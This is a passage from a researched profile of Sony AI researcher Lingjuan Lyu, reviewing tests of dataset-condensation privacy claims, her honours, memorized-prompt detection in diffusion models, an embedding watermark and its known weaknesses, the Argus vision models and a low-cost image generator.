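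To test an extreme case, they removed all but one image of a class from CIFAR-10 and made a second dataset with two images of that class. They condensed both datasets many times and trained models on the results. An attacker could tell every time which dataset a model came from, so the method failed to hide the added image.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires far more real images than synthetic ones. But differential privacy has to hold for every dataset, and the case is plausible, since a hospital might have only one or two patients with a rare disease.

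No public reply from Dong, Zhao or Lyu is known. In May 2026, the abstract by Dong and colleagues on Sony AI's website still presented condensation as a way to generate private data.

### Later tests of dataset condensation

Zhao and Zhang (2025) ran the most useful test of the original claim in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (This is Yunpeng Zhao, not Lyu's co-author Bo Zhao, whom they thank for discussions.) They mislabelled some CIFAR-10 images, because models tend to memorize mislabelled examples, and measured how well an attacker could tell which of these images were in the training data. They allowed the attacker to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the images that weren't in the training data. At that rate, random guessing would identify about 0.1% of those that were.

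| Training method | Test accuracy | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 94.78% | 100.00% |
| Distribution matching from private images | 84.33% | 18.02% |
| Distribution matching from noise | 72.52% | 0.24% |
| Distribution matching from public images | 75.00% | 0.18% |
| Trajectory matching from private images | 81.81% | 1.51% |
| Trajectory matching from public images | 80.42% | 0.18% |
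| DP-SGD | 83.26% | 0.40% |
| DP-SGD tuned for accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% |

Trajectory matching is a newer form of condensation. It makes a model trained on synthetic images follow the same path through training as one trained on the real images.

These results partly support Dong and colleagues, who had said that the starting images were the main danger and that starting from noise was much safer. Zhao and Zhang found the same. With distribution matching, the attacker identified 88.89% of the vulnerable images used as starting points, but only 0.16% of the others. A fifth of the private images were starting points, which explains the overall figure of about 18%.

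But safety came with a large loss of accuracy. Distribution matching from noise was almost 11 points less accurate than DP-SGD, which leaked only slightly more. Trajectory matching from public images came closer to DP-SGD, but it took about 100 times as long to train.

Zhao and Zhang also found that a low attack score can be misleading. When trajectory matching started from private images, the attacker identified few members, but the synthetic images looked almost the same as the private ones, so anyone who received the synthetic set could see nearly what the private images showed.

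*Turning Black Box into White Box* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) reported much larger leaks from five trajectory-matching methods. The attacker has the synthetic dataset and first works out how its owner made it from how the loss falls when a model trains on it. The attacker then trains a similar model and uses the outputs of all its layers to guess which examples were in the original data. On CIFAR-10, these guesses were 70% to 94% accurate, equivalent to an attack advantage of 40% to 88%. The attack generally worked better on synthetic sets that trained more accurate models.

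These figures warrant some caution. Chen and colleagues gave the attacker a separate collection, CINIC-10, as additional data for CIFAR-10. If the non-members in the test also came from CINIC-10, the attacker may partly have learned to tell the two collections apart. Chen and colleagues also claimed to recover private images, but they counted an image as recovered if a model assigned it to the right class, so a convincing picture of any horse could pass.

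Chen and colleagues did not test distribution matching. Citing the 2022 paper, they accepted that older methods might help privacy, but argued that this is not true of the best current ones. That seems plausible, because a synthetic set that captures more of the original data can reveal more of it.

Other researchers have added the missing guarantee. Zheng and Li (2024), in *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, called the link Dong and colleagues drew to differential privacy "problematic" and proposed two replacements. One limits the size of each real image's features and adds random noise to their sum before matching the synthetic images to it. This let them prove a bound on the privacy loss, which grows with the number of steps.

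Zheng and Li conceded that this may not be more accurate than DP-SGD. Its advantage is that a hospital could share one synthetic dataset and let others train as many models on it as they like, with no further loss of privacy. In *DP-GENG*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved on such methods by starting with images from a differentially private generator, and reported a gain of 11.6% over earlier methods.

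Researchers now generally treat condensation without added noise as offering no privacy guarantee. *SoK* (2025), a review of ways to limit the use of personal data, describes a more modest benefit, which is that fewer parties need to see the original records. *A Discrepancy-Based Perspective on Dataset Condensation* (2025) explicitly warns against confusing resistance to membership inference with differential privacy.

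### Other honours

Lyu once reported "10+" best paper awards on her pages, and on her newest homepage she claims 20 "from top venues". That page's news list includes 11 paper prizes. Only three appear to come from main conferences: the ICML award, a runner-up prize at CIKM 2022 (a conference on information and knowledge management), and an area chair award for a paper on watermarks at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing.

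The other eight are from workshops, which are smaller meetings held alongside a conference. Six of the workshops were about federated learning, including ones at IJCAI in 2020, 2023 and 2024. The remaining two covered AI for transport and deep learning for connected devices. A workshop prize is a real distinction, but there is much less competition for it than at the main conference, so "20 best paper awards from top venues" overstates her record.

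Lyu describes the ICML award as "Top 0.81%". This is presumably a share of accepted papers, not submissions, since ten papers are 0.81% of about 1,235.

Her personal honours vary in how much is known about their basis:

- **IBM PhD Fellowship (2017).** IBM awards these to doctoral students. Lyu does not say what IBM cited in her case.
- **IJCAI Early Career Spotlight (2023).** IJCAI is a general AI conference, and the spotlight is for researchers at an early stage of their careers. She gives no citation for this one either.
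- **AI's 10 to Watch (2024).** The IEEE, an engineering association, chose ten people from over 30 nominations. Its citation credits Lyu with collaborative fairness and the COALA platform, which makes this the best-documented of her personal honours.
- **MIT TR35 China.** This is the Chinese version of *MIT Technology Review*'s list of innovators under 35. Lyu gives neither a year nor a citation. Her news list runs from newest to oldest and places the award between ICML 2025 and NeurIPS 2025 papers, so she probably announced it in mid-2025.

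She also lists a 2022 IEEE Outstanding Leadership Award, but does not say which part of the organisation gave it or why. Her listing among the "World's Top 2% Scientists" in 2023 and 2024 comes from a ranking determined by citations rather than by a judging panel.

### Professional service

Lyu lists herself as "Chair" of the NeurIPS 2024 datasets and benchmarks track, which is for papers on new datasets and ways to test models. This may mean that she helped to run the whole track, or that she was an area chair, who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers.

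The workshops she has helped to organize have changed along with her research. She co-organized one on privacy in vision and imaging at the ECCV conference in 2024. In 2025, she announced workshops on federated learning for computer vision at CVPR, on memorization in large general-purpose models at ICML, and on federated learning and generative AI at IJCAI. She also stayed involved in condensation, serving on the committee of the first Dataset Distillation Challenge at ECCV 2024.

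Her keynote talks have mostly been at federated-learning workshops, including those at AAAI in 2022, NeurIPS in 2023 and CVPR in 2024. She has also given an invited talk at NIST, the US government's standards institute.

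## Image generators, compact vision models and her public views

In a July 2025 interview with Sony AI, Lyu divided the recent history of AI privacy into the periods before and after the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large models. Earlier models were small, and few AI researchers worried about privacy. Large models memorize more sensitive data and are open to more kinds of attack. She said older privacy techniques often cost too much or make the product worse. Image generators also created ownership problems and made it harder to tell real images from artificial ones.

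In 2023, the PPML team moved from private sensing into low-cost image generators and vision foundation models (single models for many image tasks). Lyu argues that developers must build privacy and intellectual property protection into models from the start, because a leak can begin at any stage, from collecting the data to using the finished model.

She said that the team had used federated-learning techniques in developing its vision models. On its page about the team's work, *Privacy and Data Protection*, Sony AI says the team aims to develop a competitive vision model "in a privacy-preserving and responsible manner". However, the team's two main papers on the new models are about cost, and they describe conventional training on public datasets. The research on privacy and ownership is mostly in separate papers.

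### Recognizing memorized prompts

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. For some prompts, the result is a near copy of a training image. Midjourney, for example, banned the word "Afghan" from prompts to stop its generator from imitating a famous copyrighted photograph of an Afghan girl, but the ban did not prevent the copies.

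Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a quick way to recognize such prompts. Wen and Liu did the work as interns at Sony AI, and Lyu was the last author.

At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions steers the image towards the text. With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise still determines much of the layout and colour, so different starts give different pictures. With a memorized prompt, the model produces the same picture from almost any start. The text must therefore have an unusually strong influence, which makes the difference between the predictions larger. Wen and colleagues average its size over T steps:

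d = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(xₜ, e) − ε(xₜ, e₀)‖

Here xₜ is the noisy image at step t, ε is the predicted noise, e is the prompt in numerical form and e₀ is the empty prompt. If d is above a chosen threshold, the prompt is probably memorized. (One sentence in the paper has "beneath" the threshold, but the results make clear that this is a slip.)

They tested the signal on Stable Diffusion v1, a widely used open image generator, with 500 prompts known to produce copies and 2,000 that they assumed did not. They compared it with an earlier method that generates many images from one prompt and checks whether the images look alike. The table shows how many memorized prompts each method detected while wrongly flagging 1% of the other prompts.

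| Method | Images per prompt | Steps used | Memorized prompts caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text signal | 1 | First | 76.0% | 0.2 s |
| Text signal | 1 | First 10 | 94.4% | 1.9 s |
| Text signal | 4 | First 10 | 98.2% | 7.5 s |
| Comparing images | 16 | All 50 | 52.3% | 39.6 s |
| Comparing images | 32 | All 50 | 53.0% | 79.5 s |

A company could thus stop the generator before it finishes a copy. But a false-alarm rate of 1% could be a nuisance. If one prompt in 1,000 were memorized, then among 100,000 prompts the fastest version would catch 76 of the 100 memorized ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. These false alarms matter less if the company adjusts flagged prompts rather than refusing them.

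### Responsible words and remedies

Wen and colleagues also used the signal to find the words responsible for the copying. They calculated how much a small change in each word's numerical form would change the signal, averaged over the steps. In their examples, changing the two highest-scoring words stopped the copying, while even extensive changes to the other words did not. Some of the responsible words were symbols or seemed trivial, so a person would have struggled to find them.

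For a finished model, their remedy is to adjust the prompt's numerical form until the signal at the first step falls to a target value. This takes at most six seconds and uses some extra memory. During training, a developer can instead skip any example whose signal is too high, since the model has probably already learned it. This lengthens training by about 10%.

To test both remedies, they trained Stable Diffusion further on 200 images repeated 200 times each, mixed with 120,000 others. The remedies reduced copying and kept the images closer to the prompt than the best earlier method, which inserts random words. Stronger settings prevent more copying but make the images follow the prompt less closely.

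Other researchers still use the signal as a baseline. *Broken Memories* (2026) compares a new detector with it and two others on Stable Diffusion versions 1.4 to 2.1. The test's 500 memorized prompts appear to be the same ones Wen and colleagues used. Success on them is little evidence that a detector would work on newer generators or find copies not yet discovered.

The main refinement since 2024 concerns partial copies. Wen and colleagues had noticed that the signal is somewhat weaker when an image copies only the template of a training image and changes its colours or style. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) distinguishes whole copies from partial ones and uses the model's attention to different patches to locate the copied part, which a single score for each prompt can't do. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models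 through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (2026) continued the search for better detectors.

### A watermark for text embeddings

Lyu has also worked on protecting models from theft, including as the sixth of ten authors on the watermarking paper that won an area chair award at ACL 2023.

It concerns embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. OpenAI and other companies sell them to customers who build search engines, spam filters and similar tools. A dishonest customer can collect enough embeddings to train a cheap imitation of the model and sell a rival service. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, hid a mark in the embeddings that the imitation would inherit:

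1. The owner secretly chooses 20 trigger words of medium frequency, each found in 0.5% to 1% of texts, and one target embedding.
2. When a customer submits a text, the service counts the different trigger words in it, up to a maximum of four, and divides by four. This gives a weight Q.
3. The service mixes the text's true embedding with the target, in the proportions 1 − Q and Q, and rescales the result to length 1.

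A text with one trigger word gets an embedding that is three-quarters true embedding and one-quarter target, and a text with four trigger words gets the target itself. Most texts contain no trigger words, so the mark has little effect on honest customers. On four datasets, the mark changed the accuracy of classifiers built on the embeddings by at most 0.21 percentage points.

To test a suspected copy, the owner sends it some texts of four trigger words and others of four ordinary words. If the service is a copy, its embeddings for the trigger texts should be closer to the target. Peng and colleagues compared the two groups with a standard statistical test and set the threshold for alleging theft at a p-value of 0.005. The p-value was below 0.00001 on every dataset for copies trained on marked embeddings and always above 0.03 for copies trained on unmarked ones, so the test produced no false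 positives.

A thief could defeat this version by shifting the order of the numbers in every embedding. Peng and colleagues solved this by requesting an embedding of the target text from the suspected service and measuring closeness to that instead.

*RegionMarker* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists the mark as failing against two of three kinds of attack. In one, the thief groups the embeddings, picks out suspicious ones and removes the component they share. In the other, the thief uses software to reword texts before submitting them, which tends to remove the trigger words. The paper's detailed results cover two later methods that also use trigger words, and both failed the rewording test.

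*Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also describes trigger words as vulnerable to rewording. Both groups were promoting replacements for the 2023 design, but the weakness does follow directly from that design. Their methods keep much of it, including the statistical test, but apply the mark to regions of meaning rather than particular words.

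### Argus

Lyu told Sony AI that the vision foundation model Argus was among her team's most exciting projects. Large vision models need more memory and computing power than many cameras and other small devices have. Lyu's team designed Argus to be small from the beginning, whereas many developers shrink a large model after training it.

*Argus* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on DINOv2, a Meta model that converts images into general-purpose features, and leaves it unchanged. It adds a small network called an adapter, which supplies detail at several scales. Each task also has its own decoder, which turns the features into an answer such as a label or a depth map. Excluding the decoders, the model has about 100 million parameters, of which the team trained only the adapter's 13.6 million.

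They first trained the adapter on five tasks at once, including classification, object detection and pose estimation. This took about four days on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They then froze the adapter and trained only decoders for seven more tasks, which took less than 12 hours. The training used about 1.6 million images, not counting those Meta used for DINOv2.

In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column gives the best result among the other models that Zhuang and colleagues listed.

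| Task | Argus | DINOv2 with similar decoders | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel | 56.5 | 52.5 | 54.9 (Florence-2, 232 million parameters) |
| Object detection | 58.6 | 55.1 | 62.4 (Florence, 893 million) |
| Image classification | 86.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 (Florence, 893 million) |
| Pose estimation | 77.0 | 57.2 | 76.7 (GLID, 126 million) |

These are strong results for a model of this size. Zhuang and colleagues report that Argus came first on 10 of 12 tasks, but on five of the 12 its only competitor was DINOv2. The adapter added almost 20 points on pose estimation but only 0.1 on finding the most prominent object in a picture.

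Lyu says the team took nine months to build the first version and six more to extend it from 12 tasks to 17. Her homepage lists the additions as reading text, removing rain, removing noise, increasing resolution and detecting gaze. The conference paper has no results for these five, and Sony AI's page on the group's research, *Vision and Sensing*, still gives the number as 12.

Adding new tasks takes few resources, but the method may limit their accuracy. When Zhuang and colleagues left object detection and a related task out of the first stage and added them later, the detection score fell from 57.7 to 54.2.

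In *Selected Impacts*, Lyu writes that her team has deployed vision models on devices with as little as a few megabytes. The published version of Argus can't be one of these models, because its 100 million parameters take up about 100 megabytes even at one byte each.

### An image generator for $1,890

In *Stretching Each Dollar*, Sehwag, Kong and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model with 1.16 billion parameters for $1,890 in computing costs. They presented the work at CVPR 2025, a leading computer-vision conference, where Zhuang and colleagues also presented Argus. Lyu gives the training time as 2.5 days on eight H100 chips, but the figure in the paper is 2.6.

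The model divides each image into patches, and the cost of training rises with the number of patches it processes. At the lower of the two resolutions used, an image has 256 patches, so randomly discarding 75% of them leaves 64. In earlier attempts by others, quality fell sharply when more than half the patches were discarded, because the network received no information about the missing parts.

Sehwag and colleagues discard 75% of the patches only after running all of them through a small network, the patch mixer, which adds information about the rest of the image to each patch. They pass the remaining patches to the main network, which does most of the computing. At each resolution, they finish with a short period of training on complete images.

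A simpler way to save money is to train a smaller model on complete images. Sehwag and colleagues compared this with masking in small-scale tests that used the same amount of computation. They measured the statistical difference between generated and real images using FID, where lower is better. Masking 75% of the patches did slightly better than shrinking the model, with an FID of 6.96 compared with 7.09, but masking 87.5% did worse, with 8.35 compared with 7.52.

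The next table compares the full-size model with three others. GenEval measures whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Training days on eight A100 chips | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony AI's model | 6.6 | 12.66 | 0.46 |
| PixArt-α | 94.1 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 781.2 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
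| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1,041.6 | 9.12 | 0.50 |

Lyu describes the model as matching the quality of Stable Diffusion versions 1 and 2. Its GenEval score is about the same as theirs, but its FID is worse than both. It also had trouble rendering even simple words and passed only 9% of the tests on placing objects correctly.

The $1,890 covers the final training run, at $30 an hour for eight chips, but not the one-time cost of converting the images and captions into numerical form. The project also benefited from work done with much larger budgets. Its model depends on an image compressor and a text encoder that others had trained, and about 40% of its 37 million training images came from other image generators.

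Training with artificial images barely changed the model's FID or GenEval scores. But when Sehwag and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of human judges, it chose the model trained on both real and artificial images in 63% of comparisons on one set of prompts, and the model trained only on real images in 21%.

### Successors in 2026

Lyu said in July 2025 that the team was trying to combine perception, understanding and generation in one model. The team has since published two pieces of work toward that goal.

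*Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced ArgusVLM, a family of models with 256 million to 2 billion parameters that describe images and answer questions about them. The paper also investigated why small models of this kind are often slow. One with 256 million parameters took 345 milliseconds to begin its answer, while a model about 30 times as large took 177.

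Most of the delay came from preparing the image and text on the CPU before the model ran. Huang and colleagues streamlined this step, which cut the small model's time to 23 milliseconds. They also tried storing numbers less precisely, a common way to speed up large models, but the extra conversions made a small one 6.4% slower.

*Argus-Unified* (Zhuang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines image understanding and generation. Understanding works best with detailed image features, while its method of generation requires a fixed set of image codes that the model can predict one by one, like words. It derives both the features and the codes from a single frozen image encoder. Training cost about $2,000 and used 15.6 million images and image-text pairs, though it started from an existing vision-language model.

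The version with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model scored 61.4 on GQA, a test of answering questions about images, while two rivals of similar size scored 55.1 and 56.3. On GenEval it scored 0.66, above the $1,890 generator's 0.46 but below the 0.71 and 0.74 of two other small models.

### Public statements

In 2023, Lyu published *A Pathway Towards Responsible AI Generated Content* at IJCAI. Sony AI's staff profile lists her as the paper's only author. In the abstract, she called AI-generated content "a double-edged sword" and noted criticism of how responsibly people were using it.

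Lyu made her fullest public comments in the July 2025 interview with Sony AI. She said it was a misconception that training on pre-processed data, or with people's consent, automatically makes a model comply with privacy rules. Information can still leak through the structure of the data, the training process or the output. "Sanitizing the input doesn't always sanitize the outcome," she said. The memorization research supports part of this, since a model can reproduce a training image whether or not the image's owner agreed to its use.

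She also advised designers to follow the strictest privacy and intellectual-property laws that might apply. A product that is legal in Japan may not be legal in the United States or the European Union, and building a separate version for each region takes time and money. Her advice is practical for a global company when one country's law is stricter than another's, but less useful when the laws impose different kinds of requirements.

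In the same interview, Lyu said that artificial general intelligence "remains a distant goal", without estimating a date. She saw robots that use AI to help in the physical world as an emerging development. She acknowledged that AI carries risks, but said it could help with some of humanity's greatest challenges if there is thoughtful governance and cooperation between disciplines. She hoped it would improve healthcare, education and creative work, and said people should judge its success by whether it reduces inequality and drudgery and preserves human agency.
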